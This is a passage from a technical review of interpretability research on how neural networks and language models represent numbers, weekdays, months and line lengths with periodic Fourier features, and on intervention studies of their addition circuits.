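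When they took the DFT of the embeddings in the usual order, they saw some periodic bands but could not relate them to the multiplication table. They then separated the classes and ordered each one by exponents. Some classes need more than one exponent per number, and for these they used a DFT with several dimensions. The 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, for instance, form a 2 × 4 × 10 grid. After this step, a few frequencies held most of the power:

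| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Embedding power at key frequencies | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | Not given | Not given | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | Not given | Not given | 99.4% |

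The eighth class contains only zero. The embedding results are impressive for the larger classes, where an even spread would put only about 10 per cent of the power at 8 of 79 frequencies. They are less impressive for the class of eight numbers, where an even spread would put 57 per cent of the power at four of the seven frequencies.

The logits fit the theory less well. The last column shows how much of their variance the local traces explain at the key frequencies, and this share is lowest for the largest class. Every number in that class has an ordinary inverse, so the original account of Chughtai and colleagues should already apply there. The comparison covers only answers within the correct class, so a high share does not explain how the network rules out answers from the other seven classes.

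Evidence about that step comes from the attention heads. One head's weights changed in blocks that lined up with the classes, while the other three had finer periodic patterns. We would expect this if that head helped identify the class, but Chen and colleagues did not check by removing or replacing any part of the network. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave the hidden layer's multiplication unexplained.

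The method also requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor, a condition that about 61 per cent of whole numbers meet. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does not meet it. Modulo 12, 6 × 6 = 0, so every later power of 6 is also 0, and the powers do not form a cycle on which a periodic wave could be defined.

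## Periodic number features observed in language models

The networks described so far each learned one operation from a table of examples. The number embeddings of language models also contain periodic components, even though these models learn from ordinary text, where numbers appear as prices, dates and page references.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. Meta's Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so their number embeddings form a list of 1,000 vectors. To get a spectrum, researchers keep this list in counting order, take the DFT of each coordinate along it, and add up the power over all the coordinates. The order was arbitrary in modular addition, but it matters in text because people use 7 and 8 in more similar ways than 7 and 512.

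### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found large components at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pretrained models. Fu and colleagues later found peaks at the same periods in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and in language models with other designs, such as Mamba. They also found them in GloVe and FastText, older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from its neighbours in text. The same peaks appeared without a model, in the DFT of how often each number occurred in a body of training text.

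The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 probably arise because people favour round numbers. If multiples of ten were twice as common as each other number, and the rest were equally common, the relative counts from 0 to 10 would be 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and the pattern would repeat. Apart from the constant term, the spectrum would have equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A preference for multiples of ten is therefore enough to produce peaks at periods 2 and 5 as well as 10.

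Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 frequencies were strongest in every model's number embeddings. Randomly chosen word pieces showed no such agreement, but this is a lenient comparison, since random word pieces have no natural order. The researchers also trained probes made of sine waves to read a number's exact value from the models' inner layers. In most cases, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate on numbers left out of their training. Because the probes could use waves of any frequency, this result shows that sine waves are a good way to read the value, but it does not show that periods 2, 5 and 10 carry it.

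### Power without a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues group N numbers by their remainder modulo T, where T divides N, and average the embeddings in each group. They prove that the variance of these T averages equals the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on), divided by N. A number's last digit is its remainder modulo 10, so a peak at period 10 means that the average embedding varies with the last digit, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover that digit.

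If that power is zero, all the averages are equal. A linear probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they mainly use, then does no better than guessing. Their theorem states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 could have the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 1. The even and odd numbers both average 1, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at ½ still sorts five of the six correctly. No threshold could sort all six, because a threshold that completely separates two groups also separates their averages.

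Power at period T is therefore necessary for reading the remainder perfectly, but it is not sufficient. Place the numbers 0 to 9 on a straight line, so that each number is its own embedding. The even numbers average 4 and the odd numbers average 5. The power at period 2 is

(0 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − 7 + 8 − 9)² / 10 = 2.5

Even and odd numbers alternate along the number line, so no single threshold can correctly sort more than 60 per cent of the numbers from 0 to 9. For instance, a threshold at ½ sorts 0 and the five odd numbers correctly but puts the other four even numbers with the odd ones.

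The power at period 2 is non-zero but not a peak, because it is lower than the power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½, which is 26.2, 7.2, 3.8 and 2.8. We can create a peak by moving every odd number up by half a unit, which gives 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 and so on. This raises the power at period 2 to 5.6 and leaves the other periods unchanged. But the numbers are still in the same order, so the best threshold still sorts only 60 per cent of them correctly as odd or even.

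Fu and colleagues generalise this construction. When N numbers fall into T groups that alternate along a line, no linear classifier can exceed an accuracy of 1/T + (T − 1)/N, however large the Fourier power. For the last digits of the numbers 0 to 999, that limit is 10.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a probe can be trained to look for a direction along which the groups are far apart relative to the variation within each group. The power spectrum sums power over all dimensions, so it does not show whether such a direction exists.

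### Same peaks, different embeddings

Fu and colleagues compared a transformer and an LSTM, each with around 300 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They tested each probe on numbers it had not seen, using a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). The transformer's probes scored 96 for even and odd and 85 for the last digit, while the LSTM's were at chance on both, despite its larger Fourier peak. The LSTM's groups of numbers were about a hundred times less separated than the transformer's in the best direction, relative to the variation within each group.

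The models' optimisers also differed. The transformer's scores came from training with Muon, a recent optimiser, while the LSTM used the more common AdamW. The transformer still scored 72 for the last digit with AdamW, so the optimiser explains little of the gap. Depth doesn't seem to explain it either, since LSTMs with 4 and 12 layers both failed. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the 12-layer LSTM's scores to 85 for telling even from odd and 39 for the last digit.

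A low probe score does not always mean that the information is missing. A number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5, yet the transformer's probe for the last digit was right for about 87 per cent of numbers, while its probe for the remainder scored 64, which corresponds to about 71 per cent. The second probe probably did worse because it had to group digits such as 2 and 7, which a linear probe can struggle to do if their embeddings are far apart.

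Fu and colleagues then altered the training conditions to find out what the transformer was learning from. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the scores did not:

| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 41 |
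| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced with a random one, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

In the last row, random replacement leaves only a number's frequency to learn, and this is enough to produce the peaks. A model has to give common numbers higher probabilities, so its embeddings need to reflect frequency. But frequency mostly separates round numbers from the rest and does little to distinguish numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7. The model needs the surrounding words and other numbers to make that distinction. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that the LSTM learned little about numbers beyond their frequency.

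Remainders are much easier to read in large pretrained models. Probes scored above 98 for moduli 2, 5 and 10 in all eight that Fu and colleagues tested. The remainder modulo 3 was unreadable in GPT-2 but almost perfectly readable in Llama 3 8B. The remainder modulo 7 was readable only in DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 84. Decimal notation does not obviously explain the modulo 7 result, because a number's last digit gives no information about that remainder.

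### Waves from learning to add

Training on addition can also produce these features, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights to add numbers up to 260, each a single token, its embeddings lacked the usual peaks. Fu and colleagues found that with single-token sums up to 999, the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random initialisation, and probes could not recover remainders. When they used numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of three, sharp peaks appeared and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

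The split matters because it makes sums wrap around. To add 700 and 500 within longer numbers, the model has to write 200 and carry 1 to the next group. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, even though the task is stated as ordinary addition.

The number base matters too. Models trained on six-digit addition in base 15 had readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 15 is the product of the coprime numbers 3 and 5, but 16 can't be split into coprime factors greater than 1. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three bases, including base 10. Training models in bases 12 and 9 would test it, since it predicts readable remainders modulo 3 and 4 in base 12 and none in base 9.

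### Circles of weekdays and months

In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week also lie on a circle in calendar order, as do the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented.

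A model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. Engels and colleagues conclude that Mistral 7B calculates with its circles, whereas *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B does the related task using ordinary base-10 addition.

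Circular representations of the months can form without any calculation because of how people write about the calendar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how much more often two months appear near each other than their separate frequencies would predict. In Wikipedia, this association depends mainly on the interval between the months. In a 12 × 12 table of these associations, each row is therefore a shifted copy of the one above, as in the kernel for points on a circle, and the table's eigenvectors are again the waves of the DFT.

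Methods such as word2vec, which learn word embeddings from nearby words, keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the association between month names falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every two months they are apart, the wave that repeats once a year has an eigenvalue about two and a half times that of the wave that repeats twice, and over four times that of the wave that repeats three times. After subtracting the average embedding, the two strongest directions are the sine and cosine of the yearly wave, which together place the months on a circle. For an open-ended sequence such as historical years, the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

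Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on months appearing together by deleting all month–month associations from the Wikipedia data. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so their associations with the months are enough to recover the circle. A handful of strongly seasonal words sufficed, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

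The proofs cover word embeddings, and the extension to large language models is based on the close match between predicted and observed shapes. This account alone also does not explain the peaks at period 10. If the association between numbers only faded with distance, the strongest waves would have long periods, so the peaks must come from another pattern in the text that repeats every ten numbers.

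Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion with a small network that compresses lists of the words present in a passage. Its month features formed a circle when the network had few dimensions, but became perpendicular to one another as it gained more. They contrast this with modular addition, where the training pairs contain no correlations between numbers like those between words, and the circle forms because it helps with the task. It is therefore worth checking whether word associations alone would predict a circle found in a language model.

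### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model places the seven days of the week on a circle, their coordinates are seven samples of a wave, and a DFT cannot show what happens between those samples. Engels and colleagues interpreted the circle in Mistral 7B as a continuous representation of time, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

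Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's internal state halfway along the circle to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the state by the same amount in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between weekdays.

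When a sentence was less definite about which of two days it meant, the model's state moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the circle between the two days. Early in the network, moving the state steadily around the circle changed the output in steps, with little effect near each weekday and rapid change in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The steps are weaker evidence for this than the clock-time test, because part of the effect comes from the scores for the weekday names. Weekdays are also separate items by nature, so the result may not carry over to colours or other continuous quantities.

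### Oscillation without a repeating quantity

A language model can also use waves to represent a quantity that does not repeat. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists only of tokens.

Researchers averaged a language model's internal state for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Neighbouring counts had similar states, more distant ones had opposed states, and still more distant ones were similar again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. Within these six dimensions, replacing one count's average state with another's changed whether the model broke the line.

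Ringing can arise simply from a lack of room. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, but that takes many dimensions. To make the mathematics easier, place the counts on a circle. The table of ideal similarities then has the waves of the DFT as its eigenvectors, and the best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the two slowest waves. If these have equal weight, the similarity between points an angle θ apart is

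(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity between two points on the circle is 1 when they are 0 degrees apart, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.2 at 120 degrees and +0.2 at 180 degrees. Points on opposite sides of the circle are therefore somewhat similar, although nothing about the quantity makes them alike. The similarity oscillates because removing the high-frequency waves from a narrow peak leaves ripples.

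Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components fit the real curve closely, explaining at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The fit is not exact, partly because the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones.

Waves also make it easier to compare the character count with the line width, because one matrix can move every point of a wave representation along by the same amount, by the shift identity. Some attention heads do something similar with the model's actual curve. They line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left, and the model compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

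## Interventions on language models doing arithmetic

To find out whether a language model uses the waves that encode numbers when it adds, researchers have to change those waves and see whether the answer changes. Periodic embeddings and successful probes are not enough, because a model could store a wave of period 10, which encodes a number's last digit, without ever using it.

### Filtering out high and low frequencies

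Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, to add two numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7 per cent of held-out questions correctly. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP to the model's internal state. The researchers converted each of these outputs into logits for the numbers 0 to 520 and took the DFT of those logits. In the last 15 layers, the attention outputs had strong peaks only at short periods, around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, while the MLP outputs also had strong components at long periods.

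Waves with long periods are suited to representing the approximate size of an answer, while those with short periods are suited to representing its remainders. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 still has a value of 0.9999 at 107 and 109, so it only identifies the right region. Waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 that peak at 108 have a higher total there than at any other number within nine of it, but they have the same total at 98 and 118, so the long waves are needed to distinguish 108 from those numbers.

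To test whether the model needs both, Zhou and colleagues made the smallest edit to each output that removed the chosen frequencies from its logits. They divided high from low at a period of about 10. Accuracy after each edit was:

| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (long periods) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High (short periods) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

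The model's errors are consistent with MLPs using low frequencies to approximate the answer and attention using high frequencies to make it exact. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs left the last digit correct but caused errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing high frequencies from attention caused errors of less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out remainders. The table supports the claim about MLPs better than the claim about attention. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two points when attention is intact, but by 51 points when attention's high frequencies have already been removed. The MLPs must therefore carry a good deal of information about remainders, which the model can use when attention's high frequencies are missing.

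Pretraining made a large difference. When GPT-2-XL was trained on the same task from random weights, it reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy. Its outputs had no short-period peaks, and its answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 54 per cent from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

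That experiment shows that pretrained embeddings help, but it doesn't show that their Fourier peaks are the reason, because the embeddings also contain a lot of other information about numbers. Fu and colleagues found that peaks alone are not enough even to make remainders readable. A more direct test would filter the short waves out of the pretrained embeddings before training the rest of the network.

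Zhou and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of models they had not fine-tuned. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers and in all of GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that the models use Fourier features to add, since any method that handles digits separately, including addition on paper, makes the same kind of mistake.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, replaced parts of a model's state instead of filtering them. They studied three pretrained models adding numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

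An ordinary helix, like a spring, goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models store numbers on a generalised helix, with one line and four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The state for a number a is then approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the four circles, 27 is at 180, 144, 252 and 97.2 degrees, and 35 is at 180, 0, 180 and 126 degrees. Adding the angles on each circle gives 0, 144, 72 and 223.2 degrees, which are the angles for 62. They are also the angles for 162, because all four periods divide 100. The answers run up to 198, so the model needs the line, or something like it, to distinguish 62 from 162.

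To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer and compared the increase with that from inserting the real state. The figures below are percentages of the real state's effect, at each method's best layer.

| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Ninth-degree polynomial |
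|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| 1.5 × a | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, this is good evidence that the model uses something close to the helix. The polynomial, which has as many terms as the helix, did much worse, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. The four circles without the line still reached 82 per cent for addition. Size could still matter, because the circle of period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position.

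The helix doesn't account for about 14 per cent of the effect for addition, and about a third for 1.5 × a. On three of the five tasks, it did worse than principal components, which don't assume any periodic structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

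Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the Clock, after the algorithm found in small transformers. The evidence supports helices for a, b and a + b, but they could not find how the MLPs turn the first two into the third, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, retested the geometry in the same three models, this time at the last token before the answer. They examined quantities such as the carry and the last digit of the answer, at five layers, and set four tests:

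- A probe can find the quantity in the model's state.
- The states form a recognisable shape, such as a helix.
- The shape belongs to that quantity and not to a related one.
- Removing the directions that the shape occupies changes the output.

Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four.

That total makes the geometry look less important than it is, mainly because of the third test. A shape passes only if the statistical evidence for it grows stronger after Kumar and colleagues remove the directions of all related quantities, and 81 per cent of shapes failed. The shape for the last digit of a product is expected to fail, because the product of the operands' last digits already determines that digit. Shapes that failed were also about as likely to affect the output as shapes that passed (42 and 41 per cent).

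Removing every direction the probe had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average. Removing only the shape's directions, at most five of them, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61 per cent of the full effect. In Llama the share was only 42 per cent, and removing every direction lowered accuracy by just 5 points. The best-fitting shape was usually a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number. The ribbon's better fit doesn't count against Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, because the plain helix it was compared with had only one circle, unlike theirs.

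### Six months after August

Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 are clearly useful for decimal addition. Adding months is a more revealing case because the model also has a circle of 12 months that would suit the task. It could find the month six months after August by rotating August halfway around that circle.

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

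Llama's mistakes on months questions suggest that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle, where the step from December to January is like any other. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68 per cent when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31 per cent when it was above 24.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model adds. This method learns a small set of directions such that swapping the coordinates along them between two questions swaps one chosen quantity, such as the starting month. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18 of 32, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month in 93 per cent of tests and the number of months to add in 97.5 per cent. After that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the answer worked in 85 per cent of tests, so this MLP does much of the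 adding. Probes could not reliably find a circle of answer months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

The best evidence for ordinary addition comes from swaps between tasks. When the researchers moved the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers months questions correctly. When they moved the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. They also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March and would have the same position on a circle of 12.

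We would expect the extra hundreds if the model encodes the sum in waves. The researchers found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase at every period.

The swaps also help explain the wrong answers. For months questions that the model got wrong, moving its state into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the addition circuit as "truly general and reliable" and a reason to trust the model on unseen examples of addition. The circuit is general, since the model uses it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. But the model's answers can still be unreliable, because the conversion step fails on most sums above 24.

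### Steering the waves and switching off neurons

Distributed alignment search can pick any directions that work, even if they don't encode periodic features, so the researchers ran a second test with Fourier features alone. They trained probes on addition problems to read the cosine and sine of the sum at the six periods. They then used questions about months, weekdays and hours, and moved the model's state to the angles of a different sum. On average, this shifted the output towards the intended answer, but results for single prompts were less consistent. Steering worked for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January".

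The intervention also required moving each point to ten times its original distance from the centre of its circle. That is far outside the range the model normally produces, so the result shows that later layers can respond to these waves, but not that the waves normally decide the answer. Other parts of the state probably still carry the original sum, and a normal-sized wave cannot outweigh them.

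Evidence without this problem comes from 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. The researchers chose them because their outputs lie largely along the directions that carry the sum. They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP:

| Questions | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
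| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to answering these questions. They are only part of the mechanism, since the rest of the network stayed active throughout and accuracy without the 28 was still well above chance.

Each of these neurons responds periodically to the sum, with one of the six periods, and its output points along the circle of the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as the Fourier account predicts.

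The neurons also suggest how Llama combines its inputs, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Unlike a ReLU neuron, each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums together, after passing one through a smooth curve. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one neuron of period 5, for example, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the hours to add leave remainder 1 when divided by 5, so their product picks out sums that also leave remainder 1. On plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both factors, so the mechanism is less clear for the task on which the model does best.

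When the researchers moved weekday sums into addition problems, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of the expected 1. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0, and they say they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may agree. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the steering for weekdays used only periods 2, 5 and 10, all of which represent 10 and 0 identically.

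### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described nearly the same models very differently. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each follow a narrow rule and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it, rather than on a single algorithm. One neuron, for instance, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

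"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. In the model's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep most of its performance. The paper then compared each of these neurons with a list of rules about ranges, remainders and similar patterns. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule predicted more than 60 per cent of the prompts that activated it most. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons followed at least one rule.

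Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the rules matter. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. They also took one prompt at a time and switched off neurons whose rules applied to it, which reduced performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons a given sum depends on.

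Most of the rules can also be described as combinations of waves. A rule about odd and even numbers has period 2, a rule about the last digit has period 10, and a rule about a range of values consists mainly of waves with long periods. The parity neurons in layer 18 would count as heuristics under this scheme. The two accounts therefore largely agree about single neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "a partial view".

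The real disagreement is about how the neurons work together. In the heuristics account, they promote answers independently, and their order doesn't matter. But a neuron that only raised the logit of "14" would not help the model answer "February". The swaps between tasks show that Llama 3.1 8B forms a sum that later layers can turn into either a number or a month. A collection of unconnected rules does not predict this, though later layers might still use simple rules to read out the sum.

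Nikankin and colleagues also argue that a true algorithm would not make as many mistakes. This argument is less persuasive, because a Fourier procedure with noisy waves would make mistakes too. They found that prompts the model answered wrongly had, if anything, more matching neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but that these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less. Weak or noisy waves could also produce this pattern.

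Their account has the advantage of covering all four operations. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. The helix explains multiplication and division less well than addition. The accounts of addition in Llama differ mostly in level of detail, but nobody has yet shown that the rules for multiplication and division together implement anything simpler.

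### Adding digit by digit

In all these experiments, the answer was either a single word or short enough for the model to write as one token. Longer sums require several tokens. A natural way to describe them is column addition, as taught in school, where each column has its own total and receives a carry from the column to its right.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting from the left. In this order, each digit can depend on a carry from columns the model has not yet written. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. The tens and units contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds. The whole part of this number, 1, is the carry, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

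In the model's final layer, the states formed ten clusters, one for each digit it could write, and each cluster was divided by carry. Within these groups, the states changed smoothly with the full value, such as 1.51. The states for wrong answers mostly lay between clusters. Wen and colleagues infer that the model estimates the value with some noise and then rounds down, so it might estimate 1.98 as 2.03 and write 2 instead of 1.

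This evidence is mainly observational. The ten clusters are almost inevitable because the output weights have to separate the digits. The smooth variation is more interesting because it suggests that the model combines exact information about one digit with a rough estimate of size, much like the division between short and long waves in GPT-2-XL. The digit account and the Fourier account could therefore both be right, with waves representing the total of each column. Steering a column's total at period 10 while leaving the carry unchanged would test this.

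### A weaker effect in a newer model

Most of the causal evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2024. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested a more recent one, Google's Gemma 4 12B, on addition and subtraction with numbers and results from 0 to 99. As in the months experiments, they learned a set of directions in which swapping coordinates swaps the answer. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier features and tested the top 11 alone, both in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B:

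| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect recovered by the 11 most Fourier-like directions | 84% | 23% |
| Steering by Fourier features makes the intended number the top answer | 52% | About 5%, near chance |

Gemma's other 11 directions recovered only 7 per cent, and the full effect appeared only when Juan and colleagues swapped all 22 together. From about layer 35 of 48, the model's states for different answers form a clear circle of period 10. Steering doesn't work, although an analyst relying on that circle would expect it to.

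The 23 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the failed steering, because even the most Fourier-like directions in Gemma were barely aligned with the waves. Their average squared cosine with the waves was 2.6 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent in Llama. Steering failed across all the layers and prompt positions tested.

Gemma's newer training is one possible reason, and tokenisation is another. Llama writes any number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma writes one digit at a time and so has to produce only the first digit of the answer at the end of the prompt. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma stores the rest for later. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped one answer for the other in directions that the output layer does not use when choosing a digit. The model wrote the first digit as before, then switched to the other answer's second digit 78 per cent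 of the time. A model that works this way may rely less on waves in the whole sum. Repeating the test on a 2026 model that writes three-digit numbers as single tokens would help separate the effect of tokenisation from that of newer training.

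## Fourier analysis of yes-or-no inputs

Researchers can treat each word of a prompt as a switch that is on if they keep the word and off if they replace it with a blank. The Boolean Fourier transform describes how a model's output depends on these switches, so researchers can use Fourier analysis even though the words don't form a cycle like the numbers in modular addition. Sentences, image patches, attention heads and neurons can serve as switches too.

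### Parities in place of waves

For each subset S of the switches, let χ_S be 1 if an even number of the switches in S are on, and −1 if an odd number are. These parities play the part of the waves, and every function f of n switches is a weighted sum of them:

f = Σ F(S) χ_S, summed over all 2ⁿ subsets S

The coefficient F(S) is the average of the product f·χ_S over all 2ⁿ settings of the switches. The number of switches in S is called the degree and corresponds to frequency. The Hadamard patterns that Wang and colleagues found in networks trained on XOR are the parities χ_S.

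With two switches, AND is 1 if both are on, and XOR is 1 if exactly one is on:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | AND | XOR | χ₁ | χ₂ | χ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| On | On | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

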